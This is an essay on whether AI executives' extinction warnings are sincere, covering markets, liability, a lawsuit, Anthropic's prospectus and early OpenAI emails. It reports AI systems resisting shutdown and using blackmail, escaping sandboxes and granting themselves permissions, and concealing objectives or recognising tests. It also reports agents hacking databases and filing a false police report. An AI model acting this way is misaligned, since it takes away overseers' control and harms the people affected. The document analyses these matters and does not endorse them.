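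A share may also be worth little if everything goes well. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic* points out that many people at Anthropic expect AI to turn out either terribly or wonderfully. If it turns out terribly, nobody will be left to sell the shares. Amodei has written that if it turns out wonderfully, "our current economic setup will no longer make sense", and a fortune in shares might then buy nothing that people don't already have. The price therefore depends mostly on the futures in between, where humanity survives, money still matters and Anthropic sells a great deal of software. The analysts' forecasts collected by Asianet Newsable are about such futures. For instance, the investment bank Oppenheimer expects revenue of $275 billion in 2028.

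Timing also matters, because a shareholder who expects a catastrophe in ten years can hold the shares for two and then sell them. Fear may even lead people to buy. The investor Paul Kedrosky said in Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that the rush for Anthropic's shares "feels like the last plane out of Saigon". People who thought AI might take their jobs, or worse, saw a last chance to make money from it before that happened.

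Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that a widespread expectation of extinction should also raise interest rates, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save and borrowers must offer them more. Higher rates lower the price of nearly all shares, especially those of companies whose profits lie far in the future. Borrowing became more expensive in 2026, but WFTV attributes this to fear of inflation and the technology industry's enormous demand for cash.

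By the same reasoning, an executive who believed his own warnings might sell his shares and spend the money. Amodei sold about $280 million worth in the offering, roughly 1.5% of his stake. The sale is weak evidence of his beliefs, because the co-founders agreed not to sell most of their remaining shares for up to a year, and a founder who did not fear AI might also want the cash.

If investors mostly ignore extinction when pricing shares, they impose almost no penalty on a company that talks about it, however seriously they take the warning. A company then risks equally little by warning them of extinction whether or not it believes the warning. Amodei's forecast of a botnet that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage is riskier to tell shareholders, because they would survive the attack and own part of a company that might have to pay for it.

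## How warnings are used in lawsuits and in the share prospectus

A warning can cost a company money years after its chief executive gave it. If a swarm of AI agents did hijack a large part of the internet, the victims would sue, and their lawyers would show the jury Amodei's essay of September 2026. Plaintiffs have already begun to quote AI executives in court. A warning can also save a company money, because sellers often have a legal duty to warn people about the dangers of what they sell. In October 2026 Anthropic had to describe the danger in its share prospectus, where a misleading statement can make it liable to investors.

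### What a warning helps to prove

Someone who sues over an accident in the United States usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that harm of a foreseeable kind followed. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A defendant should take a precaution if

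cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose that spending $50 million to isolate its test systems would lower a developer's chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The precaution would prevent an expected loss of $100 million, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent.

An executive's warning can help the plaintiff establish the probability. The plaintiff needs to show only what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, whatever this executive thought, but a company would struggle to argue that a danger was unforeseeable after its chief executive had described it on stage. Courts normally exclude out-of-court statements as hearsay, but they admit a company's own statements when its opponent offers them. Under the federal rules, a company's statements include what an employee says about his work while employed there. Hubinger's post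 probably qualifies, even though he was giving a personal view. Coxon had already resigned when he posted, so plaintiffs would probably have to call him as a witness.

Actual knowledge matters more when a plaintiff alleges recklessness. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, which many courts follow, a reckless defendant knows of a danger and fails to take a precaution whose burden is so small relative to the danger that the failure shows indifference. Knowledge can also lead to punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. In California, a plaintiff can win them with clear and convincing evidence that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. A corporation there pays them only if an officer, director or managing agent was involved, so a chief executive's interview is more useful to a plaintiff than a junior researcher's post.

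In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The plaintiffs used Ford's own crash tests and cost estimates to show that its managers knew the fuel tank was dangerous. Plaintiffs suing an AI company would find some of the evidence that it knew of the risks in the warnings on its website.

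However, general warnings are weaker evidence than they seem. An executive who says that AI could end humanity hasn't foreseen that an agent would send the police a false report. The more closely a warning matches the accident, the more it helps the plaintiff. Amodei's botnet forecast would be unusually damaging in court because it gives a mechanism, a timeframe and a sum.

Legal scholars disagree about how far existing law would reach. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey argue in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) that developers who take too little care already face substantial liability, though much about it is uncertain. Gabriel Weil is less confident in negligence law. He points out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a plaintiff must identify a reasonable precaution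 the developer failed to take, and nobody may know of one that would have worked. He proposes that courts treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, which would make developers liable for harm however careful they were. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence would help a plaintiff argue for this, because courts reserve the category for activities that stay dangerous even when people take reasonable care.

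### When a warning protects the company

Sellers can be liable for failing to warn of foreseeable dangers, and a user who went ahead after a clear warning may have accepted the risk. A drug maker that lists a side effect on the packet is therefore in a much better legal position than one that knew about it and said nothing.

Catastrophe warnings fit this defence poorly. A customer can avoid harm by heeding "Keep away from flames", but can't do anything differently after hearing that AI could kill everyone. Most victims of a botnet would also be bystanders who never chose to use the product. And courts generally don't accept a warning in place of a safer design that the seller could reasonably have used.

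A warning gives better protection against a claim of fraud. Tobacco companies lost important cases because plaintiffs could show that the companies had publicly denied what they knew privately. A company is harder to accuse of hiding a danger if its chief executive often talks about that danger in public.

These effects are larger for a company that believes its warning than for one that doesn't. Suppose that, after a serious accident, a company that had warned would pay 100 more in punitive damages but 60 less in damages for failing to warn. The believer puts the chance of such an accident at 10% and the non-believer at 1%.

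| Expected effect of the warning | Believer | Non-believer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra punitive damages | −10 | −1 |
| Lower damages for failing to warn | +6 | +0.6 |
| Total | −4 | −0.4 |

The warning costs the believer ten times as much, whereas a costly signal should cost the believer less. Legal advice to keep quiet should therefore silence more believers than non-believers, unless the believers care enough about reducing the danger. If the warning saved 150 in failure-to-warn damages instead of 60, it would be worth 5 to the believer and 0.5 to the non-believer, so the law would encourage mainly believers to speak. Courts have decided too few AI cases to show which figure is more realistic. The warning may also make little difference to a believer's liability in practice, because plaintiffs can demand a company's internal emails before trial, and a believer that said nothing in public would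 still have left a record there.

### The complaint of 12 November 2026

Four non-profit groups have asked a California court to stop the leading AI companies from building more advanced models, relying heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division as defendants. The other plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

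The plaintiffs sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The Unfair Competition Law lets a court stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, but it doesn't provide for damages. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with health, safety or property that affects a whole community. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports their allegations that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. They want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models. In *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, the plaintiffs' press release as reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, the director of Irreplaceable says the freeze should last until the technology is under control and the public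 has a say in its future. The freeze would go much further than the pacing Amodei proposed, which would let training continue.

The complaint opens with the attack on Hugging Face and other cases in which agents acted without human direction. Agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The complaint then turns to the executives.

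| Speaker | What the plaintiffs quote or report | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | 2015 |
| Altman | Superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence | 2015 |
| Altman | He prepares for survival, partly in case AI attacks people | 2016 |
| Amodei | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | 2025 |
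| Musk | Developing AI is like "summoning the demon" | 2014 |
| Musk | AI could bring "civilization destruction" | 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | AI that matches people at most mental work is plausible by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity" | 2025 |

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg appears with a milder remark about making sure that humanity keeps control of superintelligence.

The plaintiffs treat these statements as evidence that the danger is real. They add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong", and cite independent experts in support. They also use the statements to show that the companies know they have no reliable way of controlling their systems. What a defendant knew can decide a nuisance case. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

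The plaintiffs therefore treat the companies' warnings as sincere. Anthropic can accept everything Amodei said and argue that a careful developer makes a good outcome more likely, so building AI while warning about it shows concern for safety rather than disregard. That argument would be less embarrassing for a defendant than replying that its chief executive was exaggerating.

Some of the quotations are also weaker than they look, and they don't help to show that the defendants expected any particular harm soon. The plaintiffs write that Altman "announced" that AI would probably end the world, although the remark was at least partly a joke. They say that Amodei's 25% includes the threat of a large-scale biological attack, but their source is a report of a Senate hearing two years earlier. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* describes the 25% as covering severe misuse and the destabilisation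 of society as well as existential threats.

#### What stands in the plaintiffs' way

Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they object to. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. That claim follows *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), in which the state's Supreme Court accepted an organisation's diverted staff time as a loss, unless the organisation had spent it preparing the lawsuit. The companies will probably reply that some of these groups exist to warn about AI.

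The scope of the order is a bigger problem. California judges can decline to use this law when a case would require them to set complicated economic policy, and a freeze on frontier AI would affect the whole economy. The defendants can also point to SB 53, the state's 2025 law on catastrophic risk. Legislators considered the danger and chose disclosure over a ban. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the state's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct the legislature has permitted. The plaintiffs can answer that SB 53 doesn't permit a company's agents to break into a government database.

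An injunction also has to prevent harm that is reasonably likely to happen. The incidents since July show that agents do escape from their tests, but most of these incidents caused little damage. The executives warn of enormous catastrophes but don't say when they would happen. The plaintiffs need the judge to connect the incidents to those catastrophes, and a 2015 remark by Altman does little to establish that connection.

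OpenAI faced a similar case in 2025, when a resident of Hawaii asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company could show it had taken the safety measures it had itself called for. In Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he cites the 2023 extinction statement and Altman's remark about the end of the world, which he concedes was probably a joke. By his account, OpenAI argued in its first response that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, and didn't dispute the danger. A company can make that argument whether or not it believes its own warnings.

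The San Francisco case has just begun. Meta declined to comment on the day the groups filed it, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### State suits over reassurance

Several states have sued OpenAI too, but mainly over harm to users. Florida's attorney general accused the company in June 2026 of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is, and said ChatGPT had given information to school shooters and guidance on self-harm. In September he asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in November. Eight other states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless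 it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

As Hindustan Times describes them, these claims don't depend on anything OpenAI said about extinction. Florida's misrepresentation claim is about OpenAI's reassurances, and the state would have had more trouble bringing it if OpenAI had warned parents about the same dangers. The order the eight states want, however, addresses a danger that AI executives have warned about, so plaintiffs may quote those warnings to argue that the order is necessary.

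### Why agreeing to slow down is legally risky

Amodei's essay creates a different legal risk, because he asked competitors to agree on limits to the pace of development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading companies agreed to release better models more slowly, subscribers could claim they were paying full price for a worse product than competition would have given them. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

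A sincere concern for safety is not in itself a defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

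Subscribers would still have to prove an agreement. Altman endorsed Amodei's call within two days, and a plaintiff might present the essay as an invitation and the reply as an acceptance. But saying publicly that a competitor is right falls well short of agreeing with him to delay a product. Companies are safer when they ask the government to slow everyone down, because antitrust law generally doesn't punish lobbying.

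If rival AI companies fail to agree on a slower pace, the reason may be fear of an antitrust suit, so the failure is weak evidence that they don't believe in the danger. But a company that doesn't fear catastrophe could propose such an agreement, knowing that its competitors' lawyers would advise against signing.

### Why a prospectus mentions extinction

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form S-1, which includes the prospectus for investors. The SEC doesn't vouch for the contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the agency has not judged the prospectus's "accuracy or adequacy".

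Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue to recover losses if the registration statement contained an important false statement or left out something needed to keep the rest from misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The SEC also requires the company to list "risk factors", the important things that make the shares risky to buy. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the importance of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size, so an unlikely danger can matter if it is large enough.

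Disclosing a danger reduces this liability, because an investor who read about it before buying shares can't easily claim that the company hid it. The company also faces almost no liability for exaggerating a danger, since someone who paid $83 for a share that turned out safer than the prospectus suggested has no loss to recover.

Suppose an AI accident takes $20 off each of the roughly 980 million shares Anthropic sold, so that buyers lose $19.6 billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that this happens and a court holds Anthropic liable for the loss because its prospectus omitted the danger, the expected cost of the omission is $19.6 million. Adding a paragraph about the danger takes a lawyer a few hours, so even a company that doesn't believe in the danger would include it. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing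 lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

An article in The State of AI draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that talk of existential risk was unusually cheap for Anthropic before the filing, because it set the company apart from competitors, but that the prospectus's risk factors are different because management can be held liable for them. Nearly all of that liability, however, is for saying too little about risks.

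Anthropic's earlier warnings also left its lawyers little choice but to mention extinction in the prospectus. After Amodei's 25% estimate, leaving it out would have been an obvious gap. Two days after Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) already discussed how the lawyers would handle the subject and included its own version of the disclosure. The mention of extinction is therefore little new evidence of what Anthropic believes, because readers could have predicted it from the speeches.

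In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion in a registration statement can be false if the company doesn't hold the opinion. If Anthropic wrote that it believed its safeguards were adequate and its emails showed that it didn't, investors could sue. A company that expressed a fear it didn't have would face much less legal risk, since hardly anyone could show that the warning had cost them money.

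### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News reports that this passage concerns advanced systems without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse or weaponise them, or if they are replicated or operate with great autonomy. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes another passage about risks to "society" if AI is "not developed and deployed responsibly". Anthropic says that it tries to reduce these risks but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful".

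Nolan notes that Anthropic also says concern about existential risk exists "within our organization". This statement is more informative than the warning itself, because a company where nobody had this concern couldn't truthfully have made it, and a court could check it by calling employees as witnesses. But it only confirms what Hubinger had already said in public, and it doesn't show whether the people who run the company share the concern.

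The passages on loss of control are more concrete. Anthropic tells investors that models could "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes the company's disclosure that models have already been observed "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions" and giving themselves permissions they had not received. The law probably encouraged this frankness. In cases against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred.

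Several admissions concern Anthropic's ability to tell whether its models are safe:

- Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.
- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".
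- Models could pass on flaws to the models they help to build, and such flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate".
- Models may recognise that someone is testing them, which Anthropic calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

The last admission comes from the confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, described in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The draft also contained the phrase about existential risks to humanity, so the phrase stayed in until the public filing while people argued over Coxon's and Amodei's warnings. The draft called safety work "resource-intensive" but did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on it. Earlier that month the company had said that safety received about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July. Investors would have learned more about the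 company's priorities from that figure than from another description of what might go wrong.

The length of the risk section in Anthropic's prospectus, which reporters made much of, probably reflects cautious lawyers and a complicated business more than fear of AI. The section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words, and its product is not widely seen as a threat to humanity.

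#### A disaster too large to insure

The San Francisco plaintiffs quote Anthropic's statement that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. They say Anthropic stated this "just this week", citing an amended filing of 10 November, but Nolan had quoted it from the original filing on 26 October.

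Insurers can cover large losses if the losses don't all happen at once. Suppose an insurer has $5 billion and sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100 million claim. It expects to pay $1 billion a year, whether or not the claims are independent. If they are independent, the chance that they exceed $3 billion in a year is less than one in a million. But if all 1,000 customers rely on the same AI model and a fault would hit them all together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $100 billion, which is 20 times what it has.

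There is also little history of AI losses from which to estimate that 1%. Insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law. These filings show that insurers don't want to cover AI claims at ordinary prices, but the reason could as easily be lawsuits over chatbots' mistakes as fear of catastrophe. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares the exclusions to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded hacking from traditional policies and later sold separate cover for it.

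Anthropic's insurance already falls short for much smaller losses. It didn't fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Sellers also reports that Anthropic has promised to compensate others for some legal losses, with no upper limit. Investors would want to know about gaps like these even if nobody at the company worried about extinction.

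Lawsuits are also a weaker deterrent when the harm is too large to insure. A company worth $1.5 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay at most 15% of it, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the other 85%. In the United States, private insurers wouldn't cover the largest nuclear accidents either, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined compulsory insurance with a limit on liability and government backing. Weil suggests that courts award punitive damages after smaller AI accidents to account for the uninsurable disaster the developer risked. If a court accepted this, Anthropic's sentence about insurers could cost the company money, because it would help a plaintiff show that Anthropic knew no one could pay for the largest losses.

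### Whether the prospectus plays the danger down

In his newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones. He thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

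The difference in tone is easy to see when the filing is set beside what people at Anthropic have said elsewhere.

| Subject | Speeches, essays and posts | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| How likely a catastrophe is | Amodei: a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks" |
| Agents out of control | Amodei: possibly a botnet within 6 to 12 months, with damage of hundreds of billions of dollars | Systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" |
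| Progress outrunning safety | Amodei: "We must slow the pace" | Models may develop too fast for adequate safeguards, which "could adversely affect our business" |
| Alignment | Hubinger: no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | The ability to measure alignment "may decline" |

Mowshowitz is right about likelihood and urgency, since these passages give no probability or dates for a catastrophe. They list human extinction as one of many things that could hurt a shareholder. The conditions attached to the warnings also make the danger sound avoidable. A reader told that AI is risky when people develop it irresponsibly may conclude that buying shares in a responsible developer is safe.

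He is less persuasive about alignment. Few companies tell investors, as Anthropic does, that their product may conceal its objectives and that they may become worse at noticing. A reader who understood those sentences would learn more from them about how control could fail than from Amodei's percentage. The cover page also says that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This warns shareholders that the company may give up some profit for safety, but doesn't specify how much.

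We would expect the same cautious wording from a company that was sincerely afraid. Its lawyers would want to mention every danger to comply with securities law, but they would avoid probabilities, dates and anything that sounds like a confession in case of a later negligence suit, so they would write that a harm "could" happen. The San Francisco plaintiffs quoted the amended prospectus within two days of its filing, which suggests that the lawyers had reason to be careful. But a company that thought the danger negligible would have received the same advice and published much the same sentences.

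The business plan is harder to explain as legal caution. According to Mowshowitz, it centers on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Recursive self-improvement is also what worries Hubinger most, and Anthropic tells investors that it could outpace the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. Wharton professor David Hsu pointed out to CBS News that Anthropic wants investors' money to build more autonomous systems even though it admits that safety may not keep up.

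## Comparing warnings across years, companies and audiences

An estate agent who tells sellers that prices are about to fall and buyers that they are about to rise is probably not reporting what he thinks. He loses nothing by making either statement, but anyone who hears both can see that they conflict. Outsiders can test AI companies' warnings in a similar way, by checking whether the warnings change when the speaker's reasons for giving them change.

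Suppose a warning helps a company for a few years and then starts to hurt it. While the warning helps, companies repeat it whether or not they believe it, so the repetition is no evidence of belief. Suppose that once it hurts, 70% of the companies that believe the warning keep giving it, compared with 20% of those that don't believe it. An outsider who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a company believed the warning should raise that to 78% if the company keeps giving it, and lower it to 27% if the company stops. Comparing warnings from the two periods can mislead if the danger has also changed, because an honest company would then change its warning too.

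### Before they had AI to sell

Altman had no AI company when he wrote his two blog posts on machine intelligence in early 2015. The posts, reprinted in full in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, explain how he thought a superhuman machine could end humanity. It might be indifferent to people and wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Altman granted that such a machine could also solve many of humanity's problems, but he called this "not the default case". In the second post he asked governments to monitor the companies building such machines. He also suggested that, beyond a certain point, developers should work only on computers cut off from any network, and a person should approve each round of self-improvement.

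Amodei's interest in the subject is just as old. Altman thanked him "especially" for reading drafts of the posts. In June 2016, when Amodei worked at Google, he and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about how AI systems cause accidents. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess might switch off its own camera. Amodei and his co-authors deliberately avoided extreme scenarios, so the paper is good evidence that he worried about controlling AI but weaker evidence that he expected a catastrophe.

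These documents are evidence against the view that the companies invented the fear to sell chatbots. Amodei and his co-founders started Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

But Altman did have something to gain in 2015, because he would soon be looking for donors and researchers. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. On 25 May, three months after the first post, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. By June they were discussing a letter calling for regulation, and Altman proposed waiting to release it until their lab was under way.

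OpenAI's mission also helped with hiring. That December, Musk wrote that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract top talent. Altman told him that recruits who expected higher offers from DeepMind were saying that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. One founding researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 each plus some Y Combinator stock. A reputation for caring about humanity was therefore valuable to OpenAI long before it had a product, although the recruits may have cared as much about its non-profit status as about any danger from AI.

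Even if Altman was sincere in 2015, he may have changed his mind since, and people can hold a belief without acting on it. In September 2017, OpenAI was negotiating with Musk over a for-profit structure. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led its research, admitted in an email to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. In the same email, they criticised AI experts who dismissed safety (OpenAI, 2024, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*). The admission is believable because it embarrassed them. It suggests that concern about safety did not stop money from guiding a major decision.

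### How Altman's tone softened

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, writes in its index of AI companies' safety practices that Altman "appears to have tempered his warnings". In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us". In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicted that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society adapts quickly.

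His testimony to Congress allows a closer comparison, because the speaker and the kind of audience stayed the same. In 2023 he urged senators to introduce federal licensing and outside audits. In May 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. A licence is a form of government approval, so he came close to opposing his 2023 proposal.

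Between the two hearings, OpenAI grew much bigger, a president hostile to AI regulation took office, and hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT without a catastrophe. Only the last is a reason to be less afraid. It does not seem to have reassured everyone at OpenAI, because in November 2025 the company still described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down. Business and politics are therefore more likely explanations for Altman's new tone, although he may have been less worried than whoever drafted the company's statement.

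The change makes Altman's statements a less reliable guide to his beliefs, but it also counts against the theory that catastrophe warnings are good for business. If talk of extinction had been attracting investors, he would have had no commercial reason to drop it while OpenAI was raising tens of billions of dollars.

He changed his tone again in September 2026, when he endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. The attack on Hugging Face may have given him new evidence of danger, or he may have been responding to the public's growing hostility to AI.

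### Why Microsoft and Nvidia play the danger down

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in December 2024 that if warning of extinction were simply profitable, the leaders of the largest technology companies would do it too, since they also make money from AI. Most of them instead play down the danger. Nadella told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the New Yorker that year that AI works no differently from a microwave. In 2016 Zuckerberg called the idea that AI is a huge danger far-fetched and said disasters from disease or violence were much more likely.

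The Future of Life Institute found a similar split in 2025, and also recorded differences between what companies published and what their leaders said.

| Company | Company communications on extreme risks | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular | Regularly warn |
| OpenAI | Occasional | Altman warned less than before |
| Google DeepMind | Rare | Hassabis and co-founder Shane Legg warned regularly in interviews; Google's chief executive did not |
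| xAI | None | Musk had warned since 2014 |
| Meta | Rare | Zuckerberg and his chief AI scientist, LeCun, argued against the fear |
| Alibaba Cloud | Rare | Rarely discussed it |

A sceptic can reply that a challenger gains more from such talk than an established company with other products to protect. Suppose a warning adds 5% to what investors think a company's AI business is worth, but takes 1% off the value of its other businesses because it alarms regulators and customers. A start-up with an AI business worth 100 and nothing else gains 5. A large company with the same AI business and 1,000 of other business gains 5 but loses 10. The start-up would therefore issue warnings and the large company would not, even if neither company believed them.

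This could explain Microsoft and Meta. It also fits Cade Metz's account in *Genius Makers* (2021) of a 2014 meeting where Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. He evidently thought the warnings were bad for his business.

Other companies fit less well. Most of Nvidia's revenue comes from AI chips, so by this reasoning Huang should be warning of catastrophe, unless he expects warnings to lead to limits on chip sales. Musk started warning nine years before he founded a competitor to OpenAI. Hassabis warns even though he has worked for Google since 2014, but he also competes with start-ups for researchers who may like to hear warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic both depend almost entirely on AI, so their commercial incentives were similar, yet Altman softened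 his tone in 2025 while Amodei kept warning. The difference probably comes from their beliefs, politics or the reputation each company had built.

Lovely's comparison is therefore a good answer to people who think the whole industry is exaggerating the danger for profit, but it does little to show that a start-up couldn't profit from doing so. The difference between companies may also come from who founded them. People who thought AI was both dangerous and enormously important had a reason to start companies devoted to it, whereas nobody founded Microsoft for that reason. Altman's blog posts and Musk's early warnings support this explanation, because both predate the companies.

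### What the founders wrote in private

A private statement that matches a public one is better evidence of belief than a second public statement, provided the speaker had no reason to mislead the private listener. Musk's emails from 2015 meet this condition fairly well. In 2014 he had publicly called AI humanity's biggest existential threat. In November 2015, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, he told Altman privately that he would give the new laboratory his time even if SpaceX and Tesla got less of it, because if he really believed in the threat, "action should follow belief". Musk was going to provide much of the laboratory's money, so he had little need to impress Altman.

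Altman and Brockman had more reason to impress Musk, a rich donor who was already afraid of AI. Musk claimed in his lawsuit that Altman had exploited this fear. KTVU reports that a judge dismissed Musk's claims in 2026 after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The dismissal doesn't show how frank Altman's emails were. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

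A warning can be both sincere and calculated. In January 2018, Brockman wrote in an email to Musk, Sutskever and Altman, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and listed ways for OpenAI to keep it. One was to put more effort into controlling AI, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Brockman may well have feared that everyone would die, but he also saw that a reputation for taking the danger seriously would help OpenAI compete.

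The founders were less candid in public about why OpenAI would share its work. When they launched OpenAI, Musk told an interviewer that "we want AI to be widespread", as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*. A few weeks later a critic warned him privately that publishing everything could be dangerous. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous could use its work to build an unsafe system. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." Two months later Brockman did tell Wired's fact checker that OpenAI might hold back dangerous technology, but he didn't mention recruitment. The founders had left out that motive in public, though they took the danger at least as seriously in private.

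The emails are also often about who would control AI. Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of what he called its philosophy of one mind ruling the world. Sutskever and Brockman worried first that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" and then that Musk could. Someone with these fears would want to build AI before his rivals did, whether or not he expected it to escape human control.

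Both sides released these emails to win a fight over money and control, so they are not a random sample. Musk's lawyers would have wanted to show the court an email in which Altman laughed at the danger, but neither Field's list nor the email archive contains one. That absence is only modest evidence in Altman's favour, because executives can have delicate conversations by phone.

#### What investors and customers heard

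In a 2018 term sheet, which Field quotes, OpenAI warned potential investors that they might not get a return. It told them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play once AGI existed. The draft of OpenAI's public announcement the following March also mentioned machines that pursue badly specified goals and people who take over AI systems for malicious purposes. The term sheet suggests that OpenAI expected AGI to transform the economy, but OpenAI could have expected this and still thought AGI would be safe.

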